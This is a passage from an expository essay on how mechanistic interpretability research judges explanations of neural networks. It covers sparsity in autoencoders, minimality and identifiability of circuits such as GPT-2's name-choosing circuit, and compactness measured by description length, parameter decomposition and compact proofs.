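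But reproducibility is a weaker sign of truth than it may seem, because separate runs can produce the same mistake. When L0 is too low, training moves towards mixed features from any starting point. The same could happen with absorption, since training favours using fewer active features in every run. Selecting stable features also favours common ones. The artificial tests suggest that autoencoders miss rare features, and some of the rare features that a stable dictionary discards may be real.

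Another reply is to drop the claim that the features are the network's true parts. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that it is useful for discovering concepts researchers don't already know to look for. They accept that sparse autoencoders have done poorly when researchers already know which concept they want. In one evaluation with 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used the features did no better than those that used the activations directly. In another, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the matching feature. After such results, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

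Peng and colleagues argue that the method is much better at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. A researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline can train a sparse autoencoder on headlines, see which features predict clicks, and find candidates such as protest or economic inequality. Sparsity helps produce these hypotheses, and the researcher can then test them on new click data, so it doesn't matter here whether the features are the model's own units.

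This defence still needs tests of usefulness, and interpretability is a poor substitute for them. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared how interpretable their features were with how well strengthening those features steered the model. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the more interpretable autoencoder in a random pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. When they used only the features that steered best, the correlation vanished. Steering uses known concepts, so this isn't direct evidence against using autoencoders for discovery, but the dictionary with the clearest labels may not produce the best hypotheses.

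A dictionary can also help with discovery without being complete, because one useful feature is enough to suggest a hypothesis. Paulo and Belrose recall that some researchers once hoped to list every feature in a model, which might let one verify, for example, that the model will never lie. That guarantee would require a complete list, and dictionaries that omit different features with each random seed are incomplete.

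## Minimality: finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour

A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active on each input, while researchers who look for circuits limit how many of the network's own parts an explanation includes. These parts are attention heads, neurons or the connections between them, so researchers don't need a learned dictionary that changes with the random seed, but they are still uncertain about which parts to include. They usually prefer the smallest set that still produces the behaviour, but a network can contain several such sets, and the smallest may leave out much of what the network does.

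### A circuit for choosing a name

The usual criteria for judging circuits come from a study of one small task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

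They worked backwards from the output. At each step they replaced what a head passes to later parts of the model with its activation from a sentence containing other names, and kept the heads for which this changed the logit difference most. On their account, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. "Duplicate token" heads detect that "John" has appeared before. "S-inhibition" heads pass this on to steer later heads away from "John". "Name mover" heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

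When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, along with two heads that make the right answer less likely. The full circuit consists of 26 attention heads. It excludes the model's other layers, which Wang and colleagues left intact, although the model can't do the task without them.

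### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run a circuit C on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with an average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The other heads then carry no information about which name is repeated. Let F(C) be the average logit difference that results, and F(M) the average for the whole model. The circuit is faithful if

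|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26 heads it was 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

Faithfulness doesn't reveal missing backups, since a circuit can do the task without them. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness. For every set K of parts in the circuit,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K is the circuit without K and M \ K is the model without K. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to damage. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search that built up K step by step found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test.

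The minimality test is meant to exclude irrelevant parts. For every part v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other parts for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. Removing K first is necessary because a head's contribution may become visible only after its substitutes are gone. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of the model's total, though some contributed little more than that.

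Completeness and small size conflict. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that omits the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's logit. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. It was therefore both smaller and more faithful, but its performance fell much further than the model's when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both.

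A circuit can also pass their minimality test without being small. Suppose a model has two identical chains of parts, C₁ and C₂, and either is enough to produce the output. The circuit containing both chains is minimal by their definition, because each part of C₁ becomes necessary once K = C₂ is removed. Yet deleting all of C₂ would not change the output. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván show that a faithful, complete and minimal circuit can contain a smaller one that also meets all three criteria. They also found incomplete circuits that become complete when one removes parts.

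The best evidence for the mechanism came from testing a prediction. If GPT-2 rejects whichever name is repeated, repeating the right name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the right name again, GPT-2 chose the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

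### How automated pruning works

Researchers have since automated the search. They draw the model as a graph in which an edge carries the output of one component to a later one, which gives GPT-2 small about 32,500 edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, describe the main methods:

- ACDC removes edges one after another and restores an edge if the effect on the task exceeds a threshold.
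- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, then keeps those with high scores.
- Edge Pruning gives every edge an adjustable switch and trains all the switches together to preserve the output with few edges on.
- DiscoGP also trains switches, but an edge that is off carries zero instead of an activation from another input, so the remaining edges have to do the task unaided. Chen and colleagues call such a self-sufficient circuit a sheaf.

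All four methods use a threshold or a penalty to keep the circuit small. At least one benchmark, MIB, also judges the results partly by size, giving a method a better score if it preserves performance with fewer components.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four senses of "minimal" using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. The output is the exclusive or (XOR) of the parts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The parts compute

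v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output of the whole network is x₂. Each circuit in the table also gives x₂ on every input.

| Name | Requirement | Example | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 3 |
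| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ | 1 |

In the locally minimal circuit, v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other. Removing one spoils the output, but removing both is harmless. The subset-minimal circuit has no components that can be removed, even together. It computes x₂ without v₁, by combining a copy of x₁ with a copy of x₁ XOR x₂. The network has two copies of each, so four such pairs work. These four circuits and v₁ alone are the network's five subset-minimal circuits, and v₁ alone is the smallest.

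The stronger senses of minimality take more tests to establish. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) introduced quasi-minimality. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of tests that grows only logarithmically with the number of edges, or about 15 tests for 32,500 edges. Finding a locally minimal circuit means going through the remaining edges repeatedly until no single edge can be removed without losing the behaviour. This takes about half a billion tests if each pass removes only one edge. Finding the smallest circuit by trying every subset is infeasible, because the number of subsets has almost 10,000 digits.

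A subset-minimal circuit can be found quickly if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a condition Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. Under this condition, if a group of parts can be dropped while keeping the circuit faithful, so can any single member of the group. Testing parts one at a time therefore reveals any redundancy, and one pass through the edges is enough. The smallest circuit is still hard to find. Hadad and colleagues prove that finding it is a minimum hitting set problem. Such problems are NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves them quickly in every case, although modern solvers often do so in practice.

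Real circuits can violate the condition. In the toy network, v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ with v₂ is not. GPT-2 has heads that push against the right answer, so adding parts can also reduce its performance. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, allow for such interference in their experiments on a language model, where they check only that no single part can be dropped. They also show that a penalty on size is a poor substitute for minimality when several explanations exist, because the search finds the smallest sufficient set and misses larger ones that contain nothing superfluous. In the toy network, such a search would find v₁ and miss the other four circuits.

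Hadad and colleagues can guarantee monotonicity by making the faithfulness test stricter. The circuit has to match the network on every input in a continuous region, whichever activations from a suitable range replace the missing parts. In a separate experiment on image classifiers, they imposed only the requirement on inputs. For handwritten digits, ordinary pruning on sampled inputs left 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19 per cent of the circuits stayed faithful throughout a small region around those inputs. Pruning with a mathematical proof at each step left 15.8 neurons on average, and every circuit stayed faithful. The ordinary circuits were smaller partly because there were too few samples to show what the extra neurons did. Pruning with proofs took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for ordinary pruning, and can't yet handle the largest models.

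### Two pathways that do the same job

Even a perfect search for the smallest circuit may not determine which circuit is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence singles out one value, and explanations can be identifiable in the same sense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the simplest case in which circuits are not identifiable.

The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, both copy X. The output is Y = A or B, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so Y always equals X. Removing a part sets it to 0. There are four possible circuits:

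- The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1.
- {A} outputs A or 0, which equals X, so it is never wrong.
- {B} outputs 0 or B, which also equals X.
- {A, B} is the whole network.

Minimality rules out {A, B}, because either part can be removed without losing the behaviour, but it leaves {A} and {B} tied at one part each. A finer measure of size wouldn't break the tie. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that ignores their names must rank the two circuits equally.

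Changing one part at a time does distinguish the circuits. If X is 0 and we force A to be 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it leaves out A. The table gives the outputs for X = 0.

| | Parts | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right in both cases, but it was ruled out because it wasn't the smallest circuit. It also does better than {A} on Wang and colleagues' completeness test. When K = {A} is removed, the circuit {A} is empty and outputs 0, while the network still outputs X through B. {A, B} also passes their minimality test, since A is necessary once B is removed. {A, B} is therefore minimal in one standard sense but not in another.

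Choosing the smallest of several circuits that fit the same data applies contextual simplicity, which Branahl considers a helpful rule in physics. The rule fails here because the data include only the network's normal outputs. If the data also include what happens when someone changes A or B, then {A} and {B} stop fitting, and simplicity is no longer needed to choose between circuits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises from this example. If an explanation only predicts a behaviour, many others may predict it equally well. Restricting the permitted explanations, for instance to simple ones, can then help. If the network itself contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, the remedy is to intervene in more ways. If several explanations still fit the evidence, researchers should report all of them. The example is easy because we know in advance which interventions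 to make. In a large network, the redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would separate them.

### Counting the circuits that fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of its inputs. They ran every possible circuit in it on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently with its activations, and found 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

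They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each one's intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons. Interventions had settled the two-pathway example, but even this demanding kind did not show which algorithm a six-neuron network was using.

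As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that left out at least 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one explanation, and training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues conclude that simplicity cannot single out an explanation, and they doubt that researchers should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

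These are toy networks, and a language model has to use its capacity for far more tasks, so Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. After finding one sheaf for the task with two names, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct edges in the two. When one sheaf's edges were removed from the model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, so the model relied on them.

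Chen and colleagues tested whether the 96 shared edges were an essential core. As they found more sheaves, up to 20, the set of edges common to all of them shrank steadily. They also found a sheaf with only three edges, none of which was indispensable, because they could exclude any one of the three and still find other good sheaves. Three edges are also too few for the mechanism that Wang and colleagues describe, which passes information through three kinds of head in succession and so needs at least four edges to connect the input to the output.

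Because the search penalised overlap, these results show that alternative circuits exist, but not how much two ordinary searches would differ. Switching off more than 96 per cent of a model's edges also puts it in a state it never reaches in normal use, and Wang and colleagues had avoided setting activations to zero because it is arbitrary and gave noisy results. An optimiser with 32,500 switches might therefore assemble a working circuit that the intact model doesn't rely on. Chen and colleagues instead think that many overlapping mechanisms operate in the model at once. On either view, finding a small circuit that does the task perfectly is not enough to establish how the model does it.

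Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the answer depends on ordinary choices of method. He varied seven choices that a researcher has to make, such as how to score edges, what to replace removed activations with and how to measure performance. Every option came from published software. This gave 15,840 combinations for the same task in GPT-2, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour is located and how widely it is spread.

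Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, at 41 per cent, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next, at 28 per cent, placed it in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their edges. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. With size held fixed and left out of the statement, the location still differed in 27.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain some information, but less than one would infer from a single published diagram.

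Part of this disagreement is unrelated to identifiability. Mahale found that circuits from different combinations also behaved differently, agreeing hardly more often than chance, so many of them were not equally good accounts of one behaviour. Chen and colleagues' sheaves are better evidence that one standard can admit rival circuits. Mahale's result shows that researchers don't yet share a standard. Agreeing on how to measure performance, the choice that most affected the statements, would reduce the disagreement only to 59.4 per cent.

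Even in a language model, researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. The AI company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons made a model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires. He used three smaller models and about ten two-step questions for each. For every question, he chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, overwriting each subset's activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate name.

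Overwriting all 12 neurons made the model favour the intermediate name in 28 of 32 cases, and overwriting random neurons never did. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no shared neurons each worked alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz treats the link with confidence as exploratory because he chose the dividing line after looking at some of the results. He identified the separate subsets from the logits and did not check what text each would produce.

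Yavuz also found that whether a neuron seems necessary depends on what replaces its activation. In a test about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. Replacing their activations with those from other questions about capitals had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. A minimal circuit found by setting activations to zero would include these neurons, while one found by using activations from similar questions could leave them out.

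### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can train a network to be more likely to have small circuits, rather than search for them in an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a language model's weights to be zero during training, so each part connects to few others. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned this model and an ordinary dense one to the smallest circuit that did the task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of a dense model with similar overall language performance. Sparse weights also led to sparser activations, so in this case two measures of simplicity improved together.

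Gao and colleagues then removed only the circuit from the model, and performance on the tasks collapsed. This check rules out the error in the two-pathway example, where removing {A} changes nothing because B takes over. Passing the check doesn't show that the circuit is unique, because Chen and colleagues' sheaves passed a similar one and GPT-2 still contained other sheaves that did the same task.

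This comparison measures interpretability by circuit size, so the factor of 16 shows only that the circuits are smaller. The claim that they are easier to understand needs other evidence. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), provides some. It examined single weights instead of circuits, in a sparse model trained on computer code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary language model for comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed its two checks for an interpretable role, far more than in the dense ones. Because the checks gave no credit for small circuits, this result supports the claim better than another count of edges would.

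An explanation of a weight-sparse model explains a different network from the ones people use. Gao and colleagues try to connect the two with what they call bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's, so that a computation can pass through layers of both and still predict text well. Other methods try to find similarly interpretable units in the dense model itself by decomposing its weights into simple components.

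## Compactness: description length, simple components and short proofs

Measures of compactness try to count everything a reader needs when an explanation is written out in full. L0 and the number of edges in a circuit leave some of this out. For a token with 65 active features, the reader has to know not only how many features are active but also which ones they are and what direction each one stands for.

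### Counting bits

Under the minimum description length principle, we choose the explanation that allows the shortest complete message, measured in bits. The message consists of the explanation and corrections for whatever it gets wrong.

Suppose a colleague needs a list of 1,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1 except in ten places. Sending the list digit by digit takes 1,000 bits. Sending the rule "alternate" might take 50 bits in some agreed code, and the position of each exception takes about 10 more, for a total of 150. If the exceptions fall on every hundredth digit, a longer rule of 80 bits can describe the whole list. But a rule that lists the ten exceptions individually saves nothing, because it only moves the same 100 bits from one part of the message to the other.

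Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply a version of this principle to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a language model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for every token, the strengths of the active features. They don't count the bits that would correct the reconstruction. Instead they fix a tolerance for the error and compare only autoencoders that stay within it. The cost per token is then at most about

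L0 × (B + log₂D),

where B is the number of bits for one feature's strength and log₂D is the number needed to pick one feature out of a dictionary of D. The table applies this to GPT-2, with 7 bits for each strength.

| What the sender transmits for one token | Numbers sent | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 768 activations themselves | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| The active features of a published autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
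| One entry from a list of every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the last row, but they multiplied the two terms that their formula adds. After the correction, the autoencoder still needs the fewest bits per token. The giant lookup table, however, now needs less than half as many as the raw activations, so the number of bits per token no longer shows how absurd the lookup table is.

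The result is absurd because the formula leaves out the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues omit it because the sender transmits it only once, which is reasonable for an ordinary autoencoder. Its 25,000 directions contain 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The autoencoder saves about 4,000 bits per token, so the savings offset the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens. The lookup table's savings would never offset its dictionary, which has far more entries than anyone could write down.

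The missing corrections matter more. The autoencoder accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in the activations, and Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that comparing it with an exact method is slightly unfair. The remaining error is roughly a quarter the size of the activations, so if it is spread evenly, sending it to the same precision takes about 5.1 bits per number instead of 7. That adds about 3,900 bits and brings the total to about 5,300, hardly less than the 5,376 for the raw activations. Nearly all the saving therefore comes from leaving out the last 7 per cent of the variation. Leaving it out may be right, but it needs a justification other than the number of bits.

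Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to choose the width of a dictionary for MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different widths and levels of sparsity to the same reconstruction error, rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits, and calculated the average number of bits needed to describe an image's active features and their strengths. With narrow dictionaries, many features were active on each image, and most of the bits encoded their strengths. These features were small fragments of digits. With very wide dictionaries, few features were active, but identifying them took more bits, and the features looked like whole digits from the training data. An intermediate width gave the shortest descriptions, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset,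 and the researchers judged the features by looking at a sample of them.

Description length can also favour a dictionary that doesn't have the lowest L0. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. A dictionary with one feature for birds and another for all other animals has an average L0 of 0.5. Replacing these with a feature for all animals and a feature for birds that can be active only when the animal feature is raises L0 to 0.75 but shortens the message. The first dictionary takes 1.62 bits per input, because it encodes two features separately, each active a quarter of the time. The second takes 1.5 bits, one for whether there is an animal and, in half the cases, another for whether it is a bird. A similar calculation shows when a combination of two features is common enough to justify a separate feature, which gives researchers a reason to stop splitting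 features.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that replacing sparsity with description length solved three problems: unwanted splitting, the choice of width, and the lack of a unique explanation. The experiment with digits supports the claim about width but doesn't test the one about uniqueness, since two dictionaries of the same width could give equally short messages with different features.

A short message may also be unreadable. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore separately require that people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, so nobody could learn what every combination means.

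### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

A dictionary of features describes a network's activations, not the weights that produce them. Parameter decomposition applies the search for short descriptions to the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of pieces,

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has rank one, so it measures how strongly the incoming activations point in one direction, V, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, U, to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition. A leftover piece makes up any difference between the sum of the other pieces and the matrix.

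A second network estimates how important each piece is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the pieces and the estimates together, with separate losses for three aims:

- For minimality, one loss penalises the total importance of the pieces at each position.
- For simplicity, another penalises pieces that are important at many positions, and slightly more than in proportion.
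- For mechanistic faithfulness, two more apply the stricter ablation test, removing unimportant pieces either at random or in the most damaging combination.

A further loss keeps the leftover piece small.

The simplicity loss is necessary because a rank-one matrix can still carry out several separate computations. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 small circuits, only one of which is active at a time. Eight circuits that share their starting or target neurons add up to a single rank-one matrix, so the limit on rank and the minimality loss don't favor separating them, but the simplicity loss does. A piece that is important at s positions has a simplicity loss of s × log₂(1 + s). One piece important at 500 positions therefore has a loss of about 4,480, while two pieces, each important at 250 positions, have a combined loss of about 3,990.

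Bushnaq and colleagues connect this formula to description length. An error in a frequently used piece does damage at more positions, so one has to write the piece down more precisely. The number of extra bits this takes grows with the logarithm of how often the piece is used. They say they found the formula largely by trial and error.

They decomposed 24 weight matrices of their 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were active at each position, or about 2 per cent of those in use. The model's prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, was 2.71, and it rose to 2.94 with only the active pieces in place. The original model had reached that level after about 12 per cent of its training, so the short description describes a noticeably weaker model.

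It is also fragile under longer adversarial searches. After 160 steps, the divergence from the original predictions had reached 25, whereas a model that gave every token the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of pieces that the method labels unimportant therefore changes the predictions greatly, although a researcher is unlikely to remove exactly those combinations.

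The decomposition did better than transcoders on all three measures of sparsity when Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLP layers, which process each position separately, and measured how much the prediction error rose. The three measures were the number of active parts per module, the number of active parts that contribute to one layer's output, and the total number of parameters in the active parts.

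However, the decomposition had been trained to reproduce the model's final output, and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When the transcoders were trained on the final output as well, the decomposition's advantage disappeared. In one test, a transcoder with 16 active features per layer raised the error by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the decomposition. But retrained transcoders that had learned from the original model's activations did badly when they received the output of earlier transcoders instead, raising the error by 2.9 to 3.5. The decomposition raised it by only 0.32 to 0.42 in every arrangement. None of the three counts of sparsity would have shown this difference, which matters more than those counts for judging whether a method describes the model's own computation.

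Different random seeds also gave different pieces. The best matches between the output directions of two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders with their usual training. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect there may be many equally faithful decompositions.

They admit that they still have no principled measure of computational simplicity. Their losses shorten the description of the weights that the model uses on an input, but the goal is a short description of what the model does with those weights. The two can differ because components that are easy to describe may interact in complicated ways when a neuron combines their outputs.

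The lack of a measure shows in how Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces into larger components. They minimise a description length with one term for identifying the active components and another, weighted by a number α, for writing out their matrices. For two equally common pieces in a dictionary of 10,000 components, if each is important in half the cases where the other is, merging them shortens the description when α is below 6.6. If they coincide in 90 per cent of cases, the threshold rises to about 60. Whether two pieces count as one mechanism or two therefore depends on α, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. They rarely needed the groups, because the single pieces were usually interpretable.

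### Judging explanations by the proofs they allow

An explanation of a network should make it easier to establish how well the network performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test by using an explanation to construct a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. The explanation is better if the proof is shorter and the guaranteed accuracy is closer to the true accuracy. The paper approximates the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

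They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention head, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, and the head copies the number it attends to.

Running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its accuracy without any knowledge of this mechanism. A shorter proof treats the attention, the copying and a direct path from input to output as separate parts. For networks of this design, the proof needs to check only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, because a network that is right on all such inputs that can be made from a given list is also right on the list itself. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. Because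 attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, still shorter proofs group the smaller numbers together and assume the worst case for each group.

The table shows four of the 102 kinds of proof Gross and colleagues tried. Its last column gives the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions were correct. The counts of operations and parameters are rounded to powers of two.

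| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Separates the network's parts | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also uses the attention pattern | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplifies the attention matrix | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

This test is hard to pass with an unfaithful explanation, because the proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. A lookup table doesn't help, because using one amounts to checking every input. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs replacing the attention matrix with a rank-one approximation tended to give better guarantees for networks where the approximation was more accurate.

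Assuming the worst case is also the method's main limitation. The attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices, and approximating the product directly causes only a small error. If one approximates each factor separately, however, a proof must allow for the four errors reinforcing one another. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't add up in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a gold standard for evaluating explanations but note that nobody knows how to apply them to much larger models.

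### Every length depends on a language

The ranking of the last two proofs in the table depends on what one counts. The proof that simplifies the attention matrix leaves about half as many parameters unexplained as the other but takes about twice as many operations. The other measures of compactness have the same problem. A description length depends on the code, and the grouping of weights depends on α, much as the fine-tuning measure in physics depends on the choice of parameters.

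Kolmogorov complexity was meant to reduce this dependence. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x in a programming language L, written K_L(x), is the length of the shortest program in L that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits have no description much shorter than themselves. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages L and M there is a constant c such that

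|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof converts a program in M into a program in L by putting an interpreter for M, written in L, in front of it. This interpreter adds the same number of bits for every x. Programs in L can be converted into programs in M the same way, so c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

The constant doesn't depend on x, but it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two languages. Suppose c is 1,000 bits and two explanations take 500 and 700 bits in L. The second could be shorter in M, because the theorem guarantees the same ranking in both languages only if the two lengths differ by more than 2c, here 2,000 bits. The constant becomes negligible as the data grow and the language stays fixed, but an interpretability researcher compares particular explanations of one network. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, so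 in practice researchers use particular codes.

The philosopher's objection to conciseness goes further, because any theory, however long, can be written as one character in an invented language where a single symbol, Σ, stands for all its principles. Scorzato (2012), in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, replies that a theory has to include definitions that connect its terms to things people can measure, and that those definitions should count towards its length.

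His example is a ball on a mushroom-shaped billiard table. In terms of position and momentum, the law of motion takes about 35 characters, plus a few for the shape of the table. We can also describe each path by a new set of coordinates, ξ, equal to the ball's position and momentum at a starting time. ξ never changes along a path, so the whole law becomes "ξ = constant". But the motion is chaotic, so paths that start close together soon separate. After a few bounces, a range of ξ one millimetre wide corresponds to many separate ranges of position, each far too small to detect, so no instrument can measure ξ at that time.

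One could keep position and momentum as the measurable quantities and add formulas that translate them into ξ. Those formulas get longer with every bounce, while the original theory stays the same length. The apparently simpler theory is therefore longer once it includes everything needed to test it.

The billiard shows only that the trick with Σ can fail. Scorzato accepts that the trick works for some very simple theories, whose redefined terms are still measurable. He concludes that nobody should assume a realistic theory has a trivially short form until someone finds one. His argument therefore rules out some languages but doesn't pick out a single correct one.

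### What could tie a description to a network?

*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) extends the argument to neural networks, treating the network as a theory of the world. Scorzato counts a network's initial weights and training data among its assumptions, because nobody knows which details of training affect its predictions. By this standard, a network is a very complicated theory. Interpretability researchers instead need a measure for the case where the network is what needs explaining.

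Requiring measurable terms would rule out very little for neural networks. The billiard coordinates fail because instruments have limited precision, but a researcher can read every activation in a network and calculate any function of those activations that a computer can handle. Even a term that stood for an entire lookup table could be measurable in this sense.

Scorzato's other requirement, that a theory's length include the definitions of its terms, is more useful here. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, these definitions would include both the encoder and the decoder, about 38 million numbers in all, as well as the labels that people give to features. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the features as the explanation and note that putting them into words is a further step, so their count does not favor a feature with a clear meaning over an obscure one that is active equally often.

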